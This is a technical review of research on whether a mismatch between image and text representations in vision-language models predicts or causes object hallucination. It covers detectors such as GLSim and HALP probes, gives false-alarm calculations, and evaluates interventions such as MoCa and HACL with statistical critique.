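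The formula did less well on benchmarks with a lot of text in their images, where R-squared was 83.85%, compared with 31.26% for random numbers. One SigLIP 2 encoder had better A and C scores than CLIP (its A score was −1.81, and CLIP's was −1.97), but the model built on it did worse on MME, a broad test that includes reading text. The A score came from ordinary captioned images and the C score from photographs of things like cats and trains, so neither measured reading very well.

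All eight benchmarks in the study measure general accuracy. OKVQA, for instance, asks questions that require knowledge from outside the image, and ScienceQA asks school science questions. A model could lose points on either without misdescribing anything in the picture. The study did not include POPE, CHAIR or any other test of hallucination, so it provides only indirect evidence about which encoders make models more faithful.

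### Modality Integration Rate during pretraining

Huang and colleagues designed Modality Integration Rate (MIR) to judge a model after the first stage of training, before the second begins. A lower MIR means image and text vectors are less separated. In a series of experiments with LLaVA-1.5, they compared MIR with the finished model's benchmark scores.

One experiment varied the amount of first-stage training data up to about 1.8 million image-caption pairs. When only the adapter was trained, the finished model stopped improving at around 800,000 to 1 million pairs, and MIR followed the same trend. When the language model and half of the vision encoder were also trained, the finished model and MIR both kept improving. In another experiment, lowering the learning rate, which sets how large each training step is, reduced MIR from 3.575 to 2.808 and raised average accuracy on seven benchmarks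 from 58.7 to 60.0.

Three further experiments included POPE among nine benchmarks, which makes it possible to compare hallucination with general accuracy. Huang and colleagues varied the length of the training captions, how much of the language model they trained in the first stage, and the type of adapter. The table shows the extremes of the first two experiments and two of the four adapters:

| Model | MIR | Average of nine benchmarks | POPE |
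|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest captions | 3.588 | 63.8 | 86.0 |
| Longest captions | 3.218 | 64.4 | 86.0 |
| Language model frozen | 3.001 | 64.0 | 85.5 |
| Whole language model trained | 2.656 | 65.9 | 86.1 |
| Two-layer adapter | 3.182 | 63.9 | 86.2 |
| Q-Former adapter | 3.673 | 53.7 | 76.7 |

A Q-Former is an adapter that uses attention to condense an image into a small set of vectors, typically 32 or 64. The Q-Former tested had the highest MIR and by far the lowest POPE score. But condensing an image can discard small objects, and Huang and colleagues skipped the extra training stage that a Q-Former normally gets. Lost information or too little training could explain the poor result, so it is weak evidence about mismatch.

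The three experiments cover 13 models. Huang and colleagues don't report correlations, but their scores are enough to calculate some. Excluding the Q-Former model, MIR has a correlation of −0.77 with the nine-benchmark average (95% interval −0.93 to −0.35) but only −0.21 with POPE (−0.70 to 0.41). Including the Q-Former model doubles the POPE correlation to −0.44, so this one unusual model accounts for much of the apparent link. These figures are rough because the experiments used different training data and the models share most of their design.

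MIR therefore correlated much more strongly with general accuracy than with hallucination. MIR and hallucination could still be related, because the other 12 models all scored between 85.5 and 86.5 on POPE, a range too narrow to test the relationship well. On a test of 3,000 questions, a score near 86% has a standard error of about 0.6 points from the choice of questions alone. The models may have hallucinated at similar rates, or POPE may have been too easy to detect the differences.

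### Do better-matched models answer more consistently?

Mismatch might also make a model answer differently depending on whether it receives information as an image or as text. *Same Content, Different Answers* (van Sprang, Samson and colleagues, 2025) tested this with two benchmarks, REST and REST+. REST presents each question as ordinary text, as a picture of the text, and as a mixture of the two. One set of questions consists of simple equations with unknowns, such as 2A + B = 15, which the researchers wrote themselves so that no model could have seen them in training. REST+ also varies the font, resolution and colour of the text in the pictures.

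A model's consistency is the share of questions to which it gives the same answer in all three formats. Among 15 models, consistency ranged from 6.6% for the smallest DeepSeek-VL2 model to 90.7% for GPT-5-mini. Phi-4 solved 85.9% of a set of school maths problems in at least one format but only 36.7% in all three. Two open models with 72 and 78 billion parameters were only slightly more consistent than smaller models from the same families.

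Van Sprang and colleagues measured the match inside the open models using 1,000 photographs and their short labels. At each layer, they calculated a retrieval score, which is how often a photograph's average vector was closer to its own label's average vector than to any other label's. They kept the score from the best layer, then repeated the test with pictures of the written labels. Models with higher retrieval scores tended to be more consistent on REST.

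A model that gives the same wrong answer in all three formats counts as perfectly consistent, so consistency is not the same as faithfulness. The researchers also asked each model to transcribe the pictures and based their main results only on questions that it transcribed correctly. This filter made sense for studying reasoning, but it removed the clearest grounding failures, in which the model misreads the picture. Most of the remaining inconsistency arises after the model has read the text correctly.

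A simpler explanation for the correlation is that stronger models do better at everything, including retrieval and consistency. A model that reliably solves a problem will give the right answer in every format, while a weaker one will make different mistakes each time. The published scores support this. Across the 11 open models, consistency on REST has a correlation of 0.93 with accuracy on plain-text questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge. MMLU is one of the four parts of REST, which raises the correlation somewhat, but a language-only score still predicts most of the variation in consistency. To show that the internal match has a separate effect, researchers would have to compare models that answer text questions equally well.

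Van Sprang and colleagues leave it to future work to test whether a closer match causes more consistent answers. Gideoni and colleagues suggest, based on these results, that mismatch might also affect some reasoning tasks. If it does, the reasoning benchmarks in their own study are weaker controls, because better-matched models should have done better on those too.

### Object hallucination as the outcome

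In *Implicit Multimodal Alignment*, Shukor and Cord (2024) make the strongest claim about hallucination. They attribute it mainly to misalignment between visual and textual representations inside the model in the abstract, but call misalignment one of the main causes in the body.

Shukor and Cord measured the cosine similarity between an image's average vector and its caption's average vector at each layer of the language model. In most of their experiments, they froze the language model and trained only the adapter. They tracked one variant of LLaVA-1.5 during training and also compared several finished variants. As the similarity rose, the models hallucinated less, both on POPE and on a test based on COCO photographs. They present these results as curves and describe the correlation as clear.

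Comparing saved copies of one model from different points in training gives weak evidence that mismatch causes hallucinations. As the adapter learns, it conveys more about the image, the language model's answers improve, and the image vectors move closer to the text vectors. Almost any quantity that rises steadily during training would correlate with fewer hallucinations, even the number of training steps. Comparing finished variants avoids this problem, but there are at most four of them, the original LLaVA-1.5 and three modified versions. With four models, even a correlation of 0.9 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.45 to almost 1. The variants also differ in adapter type and in whether they had the first training stage, and either difference could affect hallucination directly.

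Other results from Shukor and Cord suggest that a model can work well without closely matched vectors. In the main variant of LLaVA-1.5 they studied, the similarity between image and text was only about 0.15 in the vectors that pass from one layer to the next, but it reached 0.58 in the intermediate results inside the layers, where the model combines information from different tokens. The measured mismatch therefore depends heavily on where in the model it is measured, and a large gap in one place doesn't mean the model can't use the image.

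Wang, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Multimodal Hallucination with Parameter-Free Representation Alignment*, asked whether hallucinations come mainly from poor image representations or from the language model. They compared ten open models of different designs, using accuracy on POPE-style questions as the outcome. They wrote new questions for images that weren't in the models' training data, using 638 from the AMBER dataset and samples of 1,600 from OpenImages. Each image contained at least five kinds of labelled object.

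Wang and colleagues' main measure is a nearest-neighbour score, but it compares the model's image vectors with human object labels instead of with a language model. Under the labels, two images are similar if they share many objects, so a photograph of a kitchen with a kettle, a cup and a sink should have other photographs with those objects as its neighbours. If the image vectors produce the same neighbours, they probably contain information about which objects are present. Wang and colleagues took the vectors just after the adapter, at the input to the language model, and compared the 100 nearest neighbours.

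They then repeated the calculation with descriptions in place of labels. GPT-4o wrote one sentence about each image, and a separate sentence encoder turned the sentence into a vector. This version is closer to a measure of vision-language mismatch, although it doesn't use the fused model's own language model. The table shows how strongly each score correlated with accuracy on the hallucination questions. The 95% intervals treat the ten models as independent:

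| Image vectors compared with | OpenImages | AMBER |
|---|---|---|
| Human object labels | 0.78 (0.29 to 0.94) | 0.70 (0.12 to 0.92) |
| One-sentence descriptions | 0.35 (−0.36 to 0.80) | 0.27 (−0.43 to 0.77) |

Wang and colleagues conclude that object hallucination depends strongly on how much information about objects the image vectors contain, and much less on how well they match descriptions. The evidence supports the first claim reasonably well but not the second, because ten models are too few to show that a correlation is absent. With ten models, a sample correlation of 0.5 has a 95% confidence interval of −0.19 to 0.86, so a true correlation of that size would often fail to reach significance. The intervals for labels and descriptions also overlap so much that the difference between the two correlations could be due to chance.

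The descriptions also put the language-based measure at a disadvantage. A single sentence about a crowded kitchen might mention a woman cooking but leave out the kettle, the cup and the sink, the kind of objects the questions are about. Fuller descriptions might have predicted hallucination better. Object labels are also words, so the result could mean that a model hallucinates less when it groups images by the things people name. The study would then support a version of the mismatch hypothesis in which the important structure is the list of objects in a scene rather than its overall meaning.

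The adapter's design is another possible explanation. Wang and colleagues found that adapter type correlated with accuracy at 0.73 on OpenImages, almost as strongly as the object-label score, and at 0.44 on AMBER. Language model size had almost no correlation with accuracy on either dataset. The ten models also differed in their training data and fine-tuning, and ten are too few to separate all these influences reliably.

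Wang and colleagues also tried tests in which models describe images freely, but dropped them because the tests strongly favoured models that give short answers. Their findings therefore depend on yes/no questions about objects, as does much of the evidence on hallucination.

### One encoder, many layers

Comparing layers of a single encoder removes some of the differences between models. In *Rethinking Visual Layer Selection in Multimodal LLMs*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained 24 small LLaVA-style models, each using image vectors from a different layer of the same CLIP encoder. All 24 had the same 1.4-billion-parameter language model and the same training data.

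CLIP's training pulls its final output towards the matching captions, so its deeper layers should be closer to language than its early ones. If a closer match were enough to reduce hallucination, the last layers should score highest on POPE. Scores rose steeply from 70.2 at layer 1 to 84.3 at layer 16, then mostly levelled off. Four of the eight middle layers scored higher than layer 23 (84.0), which LLaVA normally uses, and the last layer scored 83.7. Differences of less than a point are within the margin of error, so the middle layers may be no better, but there is no sign that the final layers reduce hallucination further.

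General accuracy continued to rise well beyond the point where POPE levelled off:

| CLIP layer | POPE | SEED-Bench (general questions) | TextVQA (reading text) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | 25.3 | 8.0 |
| 12 | 80.6 | 26.9 | 16.6 |
| 17 | 84.5 | 32.8 | 28.3 |
| 23 | 84.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| 24 | 83.7 | 51.1 | 30.6 |

The models built on layers 17 and 23 were about equally good at detecting whether an object was present, but the layer-23 model was far better at the general questions in SEED-Bench. A measure of mismatch that predicted SEED-Bench scores perfectly would therefore have wrongly predicted a large difference in hallucination between these two models. Chen and colleagues compared the CLIP layers only with each other, so the study doesn't show how well each layer matched the language model. Measuring that match for the same 24 models would be a fairly easy way to test whether mismatch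 predicts hallucination or only general ability.

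## Can mismatch measured on a single input flag an unfaithful answer?

A mismatch score that ranks models correctly may fail to flag individual errors, even if researchers calculate it separately for each answer. Suppose model A has an average mismatch of 0.2 and gets 5% of its answers wrong, while model B has an average of 0.4 and gets 10% wrong. Within each model, the wrong answers might have the same mismatch as the right ones. Flagging each model's highest-mismatch answers would then catch no more errors than flagging at random.

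Some mismatch scores can't identify a single unfaithful answer, even in principle. Modality Integration Rate, for instance, hardly depends on which text goes with which image, so it can't be used to tell whether a caption mentions something that isn't in the image. A detector needs a score that depends on the particular image and words.

### Are images less similar to their captions when the model gets them wrong?

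In *Beyond Language Priors*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) asked LLaVA-1.5-7B ten POPE-style yes/no questions about objects in each COCO photograph. They then took 500 photographs for which the model got all ten right and 500 for which it didn't, and calculated the cosine similarity between each photograph's vector and the vector of its human-written caption. The average was 0.158 for the photographs with all ten answers right and −0.122 for the others.

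How useful a difference of 0.28 is depends on how much the scores vary within each group, and Xu and colleagues don't report an AUROC. If the scores in both groups followed bell curves with the same standard deviation σ, it would be:

AUROC = Φ(0.28 ÷ (σ√2))

Here Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The AUROC would be 0.98, close to perfect, with σ = 0.1, and 0.69 with σ = 0.4.

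A bigger limitation of the comparison is that it ignores the model's answer. It measures the similarity between the photograph and a true caption, so every answer about a photograph gets the same score. A deployed detector would also have no such caption. In the same study, LLaVA-1.5-7B averaged 84.2% accuracy on POPE. If its errors were independent, it would answer all ten questions correctly for about 18% of photographs and get about two wrong, on average, for each of the rest. The score might mark one of those photographs as difficult, but it couldn't identify which answers were wrong.

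Crowded scenes could also produce the whole difference, since their captions may be less complete and the questions about them harder. Comparing photographs with similar numbers of objects would test this.

Xu and colleagues looked for a second sign of error in heat maps that estimate which parts of an image influenced the answer. When the model missed an object that was present, the maps' entropy, a measure of spread, was 5.1% higher than for correct answers. When the model reported an object that was absent, entropy was 6.2% lower than for correct answers. In both cases, the maps were more spread out for "no" than for "yes", whichever answer was correct. A wrong "yes" may therefore produce much the same map as a right one, which wouldn't help anyone who doesn't already know whether the object is there.

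### Checking each object as the model names it

*GLSim* (Park and Li, 2025) scores every object that a model names in a description, without a human caption or any training. It uses the logit lens, a technique for seeing which words a vector inside a language model is associated with. To produce its next word, a language model normally multiplies its last vector by a matrix to get a score for every token in the vocabulary, then converts the scores to probabilities. The logit lens does the same with other vectors. For the vector of one image patch, it gives a probability for "table", "dog" and every other token.

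Suppose LLaVA-1.5-7B has just written "dining table". GLSim finds the 32 patches, out of 576, whose vectors give that name the highest probability. It then calculates two similarities:

local = average cosine between the name's vector and the vectors of those 32 patches

global = cosine between the name's vector and the vector of the last token in the user's instruction

GLSim = 0.6 × global + 0.4 × local

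A low score suggests that the object isn't there. Park and Li use the last instruction token because it comes after the whole image and prompt, so its vector can summarize both. In one of their examples, a model mentions a dining table in a photograph of a birthday party that has no table. The global score is not low enough to flag the error, presumably because tables are common at parties, but the local score is low because no part of the image looks like a table. In another, a model mentions a handbag in a photograph of a motorcycle. The local score is not low enough to flag this error because the leather seat resembles a handbag, but the global score is low because handbags don't fit the scene.

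They tested the method on descriptions of 5,000 COCO images and 5,000 from Objects365, which labels 365 kinds of object instead of 80. As in CHAIR, an object counted as hallucinated if it wasn't among the image's labels. These are the results for LLaVA-1.5-7B:

| Method | What it measures | AUROC on COCO (%) | AUROC on Objects365 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | Probability the model gave the object's name | 63.7 | 62.9 |
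| Entropy | Spread of the model's probabilities over all tokens | 64.0 | 63.3 |
| Internal Confidence | Highest logit-lens probability of the name at any patch | 72.9 | 68.7 |
| SVAR | Attention from the name to the image | 74.7 | 64.9 |
| Contextual Lens | Highest cosine between the name and any patch | 75.4 | 63.2 |
| GLSim | Weighted local and global similarity | 83.7 | 72.6 |

On COCO, GLSim also scored between 83.0% and 87.0% on three other models. Token probability probably does badly because the preceding words can make an object's name likely whatever the image shows.

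GLSim is the best evidence so far that a similarity score can flag individual errors, but other results in the study make it less clear that the score reflects mismatch. Park and Li came closest to the usual measures of mismatch when they compared the name's vector with the average of all the image vectors. This gave an AUROC of 71.3% for LLaVA and 66.7% for Shikra. Comparing the name's vector with that of the last instruction token raised both to about 79%, so comparing two positions in the text worked better than comparing text with image. The instruction token's vector does contain information from the image, because the language model combines information across positions. But the global score measures whether a word fits the language model's own summary of the scene, and a model could score well on this even if its vision encoder and language model organised their representations quite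 differently.

### Evidence from the instruction

*Instruction Lens Score* (Lai, Lu and colleagues, 2026) extended this idea by applying the logit lens to every token of the instruction "Please describe the image in detail." For a photograph of skiers, the vectors at these positions gave fairly high probabilities to "people", "snow" and "ski", although none of those words is in the instruction. They gave a low probability to "bag", which the image vectors had wrongly suggested.

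The Instruction Lens Score has an image part and an instruction part:

image part = c × GLSim's local score

instruction part = (2 − ‖h − z‖ ÷ ‖h‖) × c̄

score = 0.4 × image part + 0.6 × instruction part

Here c is the highest probability of the object's name computed from any instruction token's vector, after a step that flattens overconfident predictions. For the four instruction tokens with the highest probabilities for the name, c̄ is the average probability and z is the average vector. The name's own vector is h. The instruction part is therefore high when the instruction vectors both predict the object and resemble the vector of its name.

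On COCO, the score reached an AUROC of 86.9% for LLaVA-1.5-7B and 81.0% for Qwen3-VL-8B, a newer model. Lai and colleagues also tested the ingredients separately:

| Ingredient | LLaVA-1.5-7B (%) | Qwen3-VL-8B (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GLSim's local similarity alone | 74.2 | 65.4 |
| Probability c alone | 80.4 | 77.1 |
| Instruction part alone | 82.7 | 79.1 |
| Full score | 86.9 | 81.0 |

The cosine between words and image patches is the weakest component. A single probability taken from the instruction, with no similarity calculation, scores 6 points higher on one model and 12 points higher on the other. The gap is larger on POPE's yes/no questions, where the image part scored between 59% and 64% for LLaVA-1.5-7B, depending on how the questions were chosen, and the instruction part scored between 81% and 85%.

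The best place to measure also depends on the model's design. In InstructBLIP, the instruction influences how a Q-Former condenses the image. Probabilities taken from this model's image positions separated real from hallucinated objects better than those taken from the instruction (80% versus 72%).

### Scoring an answer against a list of acceptable ones

Sarkar and Das (2025), in *Grounding the Ungrounded*, built a mathematical theory of hallucination on graphs that connect related pieces of text, image and sound. The score that they tested as a detector is simpler than the theory. It requires a set K of acceptable answers, which comes from the dataset or from a program. Leaving out some smoothing, the score for an answer x is:

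score = log P(x′ | K) − log P(x), or zero if this is negative

P(x) is the probability the model gives to x, and x′ is the acceptable answer closest in meaning to x. P(x′ | K) is the probability of x′ once every unacceptable answer has been ruled out.

The AUROC was 86% on COCO captions, 84% on VQAv2 (questions about images) and 80% on AudioCaps (descriptions of sounds). The best of the three baselines, the margin between competing answers' probabilities, scored 83%, 81% and 77%. The systems combined separate networks, such as CLIP with the speech model Whisper and the text model T5, so the results may not carry over to models like LLaVA.

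They are also weak evidence about mismatch, because the score depends mostly on output probabilities. If x is acceptable, then x′ = x and the formula reduces to −log P(K), where P(K) is the total probability of all acceptable answers. That is a measure of confidence, which may be why the score beats simpler confidence measures by only 3 points. The theory includes a quantity that compares vision, text and sound directly, but Sarkar and Das report no AUROC for it. Computing the score also requires a list of acceptable answers, and anyone who has that list could check whether the model's answer is on it.

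### Probes that learn to predict errors

All these methods use a formula that researchers wrote in advance. A probe is instead a small classifier that learns from examples which patterns in a model's internal vectors precede errors. *HALP* (Kogilathota, E G and colleagues, 2026) trained probes to predict whether an answer would be wrong before the model had written any of it.

They collected 10,000 questions about images from six benchmarks, including POPE, visual illusion tests and maths problems with diagrams. Eight models answered them, and GPT-4 compared the answers with the correct ones to judge which were hallucinated. GPT-4 agreed with the consensus of three human experts on 97% of a sample of 200. For each model, the researchers ran each image and question through the network once and saved vectors from three places: the vision encoder's output (averaged over the image), the last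 image position inside the language model, and the last position of the question. They trained a separate probe on each kind of vector, using 80% of the questions, and tested it on the other 20%.

The vectors from the last question position were by far the most informative. In the final layer, their AUROC averaged 87.3% over the eight models, compared with 69.4% for the encoder's output and 68.5% for the last image position. Seven models scored between 89.6% and 93.5%, but FastVLM scored only 61.4%. In Gemma 3, AUROC rose steadily from 71.7% in the earliest layer to 93.5% in the last, while in Molmo it peaked halfway through the layers.

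These figures are higher than GLSim's, but the tasks differ too much for a direct comparison. GLSim finds the wrong objects in a description, whereas HALP predicts whether an answer, usually a short one, will be wrong. The errors HALP tries to predict also include arithmetic mistakes and failures to recognise celebrities, which are not necessarily grounding failures.

Ashok and colleagues (2025), in *Can VLMs Recall Factual Associations From Visual References?*, studied an error that seems more like a direct result of mismatch. A model may correctly state a fact about a landmark when the question names it but fail to do so when shown a picture instead. Their probes flagged such unreliable answers with over 92% accuracy. Accuracy isn't comparable with AUROC, because it depends on how common errors are. If 90% of answers were right, a detector that never flagged anything would be 90% accurate.

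### What does a successful probe detect?

A probe can use anything in the vectors that correlates with errors, which could be a mismatch between vision and language, the topic of the question, the quality of the photograph or the model's uncertainty between two answers. In some models, the signal appears only after vision and language have mixed, so Kogilathota and colleagues hypothesize that these models' errors come from the way the two combine. Their own results give several reasons for caution about this hypothesis.

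Some of the signal exists before the language model is involved. For Qwen2.5-VL, a probe on the vision encoder's output alone reached 78.7%. This probe used no language representations, so it could not have measured mismatch. It may have learned that certain kinds of image, such as charts or optical illusions, tend to lead to unfaithful answers.

The mixture of questions makes this more likely. Averaged over the models, the error rate was 47% on questions about video and the order of events, 21% on questions about knowledge and identity, and 7% on questions about attributes such as colour, so a detector could do fairly well by recognising the type of question. Calculated from the published error rates and the number of questions in each domain, the AUROC of a detector that used only the domain would be about 64%, not far below the 69.4% average for the vision encoder's output. Within single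 domains, the probes on the last question position all scored below their overall average of 87.3%. They scored 86% on attributes, 69% on knowledge and identity, and 46% on video and the order of events, which is slightly worse than guessing.

Results from the early layers also support this. For Qwen2.5-VL, Llama 3.2 Vision and Phi-4, a probe on the last question position already scored about 86% in the earliest layer tested, where the model has had little chance to combine the image with the question. The wording of the question may explain much of that score.

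Researchers could add a probe that receives only the text of the question, to measure how much of the performance does not depend on the image. They could also calculate a mismatch score for each input and check whether the original probe still predicted errors among inputs with similar scores. If it did, it would be using something other than the mismatch measured by the score.

### Do detectors work on new models and datasets?

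GLSim's AUROC for LLaVA-1.5-7B fell from 83.7% on COCO to 72.6% on Objects365. AUROC also fell for the other methods that use the image, but hardly changed for token probability. Objects365 has many more categories, some of them hard to tell apart. Real objects might also be counted as hallucinated because their labels are missing, as happened on POPE, so part of the fall may come from errors in the test's labels.

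Lai and colleagues ran GLSim on newer models and on CLEVR, a set of computer-generated scenes with questions about the colours, materials and positions of simple shapes. The table gives AUROC in percent:

| Model | COCO: token probability | COCO: GLSim | COCO: Instruction Lens | CLEVR: GLSim | CLEVR: Instruction Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 65.2 | 83.2 | 86.9 | 50.3 | 62.3 |
| InstructBLIP-7B | 78.4 | 82.4 | 85.5 | 48.6 | 61.3 |
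| mPLUG-Owl3-8B | 66.1 | 67.1 | 75.1 | 68.5 | 74.0 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-1.5-8B | 64.3 | 68.0 | 82.4 | 70.3 | 75.5 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 64.1 | 73.3 | 81.0 | 62.7 | 77.7 |

GLSim did well on the two older models, but on mPLUG-Owl3 it was barely better than token probability. On CLEVR, it was no better than chance for the older models. This makes sense because GLSim checks whether the named object is in the image, so it can miss errors about attributes, such as calling a red cube blue. The Instruction Lens Score held up better, but the researchers who ran these tests also developed it, so they may have tuned it more carefully than GLSim.

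Detection may also get harder as models improve. LLaVA-RLAIF-V is a version of LLaVA that hallucinates less after further training. Of the objects it names, 6.7% are absent from the image, compared with 22.3% for LLaVA-1.5. GLSim detected its hallucinations with an AUROC of 72.4%. Lai and colleagues suggest that the further training removed the easily detected hallucinations and left the subtle ones.

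A working detector also needs a threshold, and AUROC doesn't measure how hard it is to choose one. Lai and colleagues set thresholds with 500 validation samples for each model, and GLSim's were 0.093 for LLaVA-1.5 and 0.0137 for Qwen3-VL. The LLaVA-1.5 threshold is almost seven times too high for Qwen3-VL, so reusing it would probably flag far too many real objects. GLSim therefore needs labelled examples from each new model, even though it involves no training.

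A more basic problem is that probes may not transfer to new models or new kinds of questions. A probe trained on one model's vectors can't be expected to work on another's, since the vectors may differ in length and in what each number represents. Kogilathota and colleagues trained new probes for each model and drew their training and test questions from the same six benchmarks, so their results don't show how well a probe would work on other benchmarks. HALP still needs a test like the one Ashok and colleagues ran, in which they applied their probes to a visual question answering task without retraining them.

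### How many warnings would be right?

Even a good detector produces many false alarms when errors are rare. Suppose a model names 1,000 objects and 100 of them are hallucinated. A detector that catches 80% of the hallucinated objects and wrongly flags 20% of the real ones gives 80 correct warnings and 180 false ones. Only 80 of its 260 warnings, or 31%, are right. In general:

share of warnings that are right = r × b ÷ [r × b + f × (1 − b)]

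Here b is the share of objects that are hallucinated (the base rate), r is the share of those that the detector catches, and f is the share of real objects that it wrongly flags. With the hallucination rates that Lai and colleagues measured, the same detector would give these results:

| Model | Named objects that are hallucinated | Warnings that are right |
|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 22.3% | 54% |
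| Qwen3-VL-8B | 10.7% | 32% |
| LLaVA-RLAIF-V-7B | 6.7% | 22% |

The same detector's warnings are right less often when the model makes fewer errors. If the error rate is 10%, a detector that catches 80% of errors can wrongly flag only about 1% of real objects if 90% of its warnings are to be right.

The example also overstates how well current detectors work. If scores for real and hallucinated objects followed bell curves of equal width, catching 80% of hallucinated objects while flagging 20% of real ones would require an AUROC of about 88%. The Instruction Lens Score reached 81.0% on Qwen3-VL. Under the same assumption, it would have to flag about 34% of real objects to catch 80% of hallucinated ones, and only about 22% of its warnings would be correct.

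Park and Li, and Lai and colleagues, also report AUPR, a measure that averages precision over all possible thresholds. Its values look far more impressive, with GLSim reaching 93.4% on Qwen3-VL, because the researchers calculated it for finding real objects. Those are the large majority, so random guessing would score about 89%.

HALP does better on its own task. With the threshold that best balanced catching errors against avoiding false warnings, its probes for seven of the eight models caught 57–80% of the errors, and 49–57% of their warnings were right. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Kogilathota and colleagues chose the thresholds on the same questions they used for testing. They suggest that a model could decline to answer when the predicted risk is high. At these rates, the model would have answered about half of the declined questions correctly.

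False alarms also add up over a long description. If a caption names eight real objects and the detector wrongly flags each with a probability of 20%, there is an 83% chance that it flags at least one. Automatically rejecting every caption with a warning would discard most of the accurate ones. The detector could still help decide what a person should check. In the example with 1,000 objects, someone who checked the 260 flagged objects would find 80 of the 100 hallucinations, while checking 260 at random would turn up about 26.

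## Does reducing the mismatch make outputs more faithful?

A mismatch score can predict errors even if mismatch causes none of them, since crowded photographs might produce both mismatch and errors. Intervention is a stronger test of causation, because researchers change the mismatch and compare answers to the same questions about the same photographs. Crowding then can't explain a difference in errors.

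Reducing the mismatch can show whether it affects faithfulness only if the intervention changes little else. Most attempts also add training data, parameters or a new training objective, any of which could improve a model by itself. The results also conflict. Some methods that bring image and text vectors closer together reduce errors, but another makes a model much less accurate. One method reduces errors by removing something that image vectors share with text.

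### Adjusting image vectors at every layer

Huang and colleagues, who introduced Modality Integration Rate (MIR), also designed a small module called MoCa to bring image vectors closer to text. A language model rescales the vectors at each layer in a way that it learned from text alone, and they suspected that this distorts image vectors. MoCa adjusts each image vector f at the end of every layer:

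ψ(f) = u × f + v

Here u multiplies each number in the vector by its own factor, and v adds a separate amount to each. The module leaves text vectors unchanged. u starts as all ones and v as all zeros, so MoCa has no effect until training changes them. In the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5, which has 32 layers and vectors of 4,096 numbers, the module adds only about 262,000 parameters.

Huang and colleagues trained LLaVA-1.5 and Mini-Gemini, another open fused model, with and without MoCa:

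| Model | MIR | Average of nine benchmarks | POPE |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 3.374 | 59.1 | 85.9 |
| LLaVA-1.5 with MoCa | 3.162 | 60.6 | 86.9 |
| Mini-Gemini | 2.667 | 62.1 | 86.1 |
| Mini-Gemini with MoCa | 2.514 | 63.0 | 86.5 |

Both models ended up with a lower MIR and better scores, but the improvements on POPE were within the test's margin of error. Almost half of LLaVA-1.5's average gain came from one general benchmark, MMStar, where its score rose from 30.3 to 36.5.

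It is also unclear whether the lower MIR caused the better answers. MoCa is trained, like the rest of the model, to predict the right words and not to lower MIR, so it may have improved the answers in some other way and lowered MIR as a side effect. A more direct test would be to train u and v only to lower MIR, leave everything else unchanged, and check whether the model makes fewer errors.

### Training with false captions

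Jiang, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Hallucination Augmented Contrastive Learning for Multimodal Large Language Model*, changed the training objective instead. When they plotted LLaVA's internal vectors, images and captions occupied separate regions, and accurate captions were mixed in with inaccurate ones. Their method, HACL, is designed to fix both problems.

They first had GPT-4 write a false version of each training caption. A white bus on a small street, for example, became a red bus with yellow and green polka dots. They then passed each image and each caption through the language model separately, and used the final vector of an end marker as a summary of the whole input. During LLaVA's first training stage, they added a contrastive loss, with the false caption as one of the wrong matches, to the usual captioning objective. For each image, it is:

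loss = −log [ s(true) ÷ (s(true) + s(false) + Σ s(other)) ]

Here s measures how similar the image's summary vector is to that of its true caption, its false caption or another image's caption.

HACL helped weaker models much more than LLaVA-1.5. On MMHal-Bench, a set of 96 open-ended questions with answers graded by GPT-4, the share of answers with hallucinations fell from 76% to 62% for LLaVA and from 71% to 65% for MiniGPT-4. For LLaVA-1.5 it fell from 52% to 50%, or about two answers. The contrast was larger on POPE's random questions, where LLaVA's accuracy rose from 51.0% to 82.2% and LLaVA-1.5's from 88.2% to 88.6%.

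Much of LLaVA's gain on POPE may come from answering "yes" less often. Jiang and colleagues report that its average share of "yes" answers fell from 99.55% to 48.25%. A model can have useful information about which objects are present and still answer "yes" almost every time if it needs only weak evidence to do so. Requiring stronger evidence would make it more accurate without changing how it represents images. But a drop in "yes" answers can't explain the improvement on MMHal-Bench's open-ended questions, so HACL probably did make the original LLaVA more faithful.

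A closer match may still not be the reason for the improvement. Like CLIP's loss, HACL's loss depends on relative similarity, so training can lower it by pushing false captions away without bringing images and true captions into the same region. HACL also adds about 558,000 false captions to the training data, which might have helped even if the vectors had stayed as far apart as before.

*What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (Chodavarapu, 2026) gives some idea of how much training with plausible wrong answers helps when there is no loss on the models' internal vectors. Chodavarapu trained models to prefer the right answer to a question over two plausible wrong ones, using 1,996 questions about positions, colours, counts and the parts of things. On an independent test of spatial relations, accuracy rose by 23.1 points for LLaVA-NeXT but only 3.2 points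 for LLaVA-1.5. On POPE, LLaVA-1.5 became more biased towards "yes".

Practice with wrong answers therefore doesn't automatically reduce object hallucination. This slightly strengthens the case that HACL's effect on the vectors matters, but the two studies aren't closely comparable. All of Chodavarapu's questions were about objects in the image, so the models never practised saying that something was absent, whereas many of HACL's false captions mention absent objects.

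The choice of false captions may matter too, since the errors GPT-4 invents may not resemble those a fused model would make. *Mitigating Object and Action Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs via Self-Augmented Contrastive Alignment* (2025) describes a way to generate more realistic false captions for videos. At each step, the model being trained outputs its most probable word, excluding the objects and actions in the true caption and their synonyms. The resulting caption contains the mistakes that model is most likely to make.

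### Replacing words with pictures

Hua, Bishop and colleagues (2026), in *TokenSwap*, use "modality gap" to mean a difference in accuracy instead of a distance between vectors. They take a written question and replace some of its words, such as "cards" or "gas tank", with pictures of the same things:

gap = accuracy with words − accuracy with pictures

Their benchmark has 1,516 general-knowledge questions with an average of 4.6 pictures each. All 42 models they tested were less accurate with pictures, by 4.2 to 47.4 percentage points. For nine of the models, they also restored the words and added blank white images of the same size. Accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the text-only result, so the longer input doesn't explain the gap.

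They then tried to reduce the gap through training. They replaced words with pictures in 116,722 written instructions and added the edited instructions to the standard LLaVA training data for Qwen2-VL-7B. For comparison, they trained another copy of the model on the same instructions without pictures. This is a better control than either MoCa or HACL had, because both copies received the same extra content.

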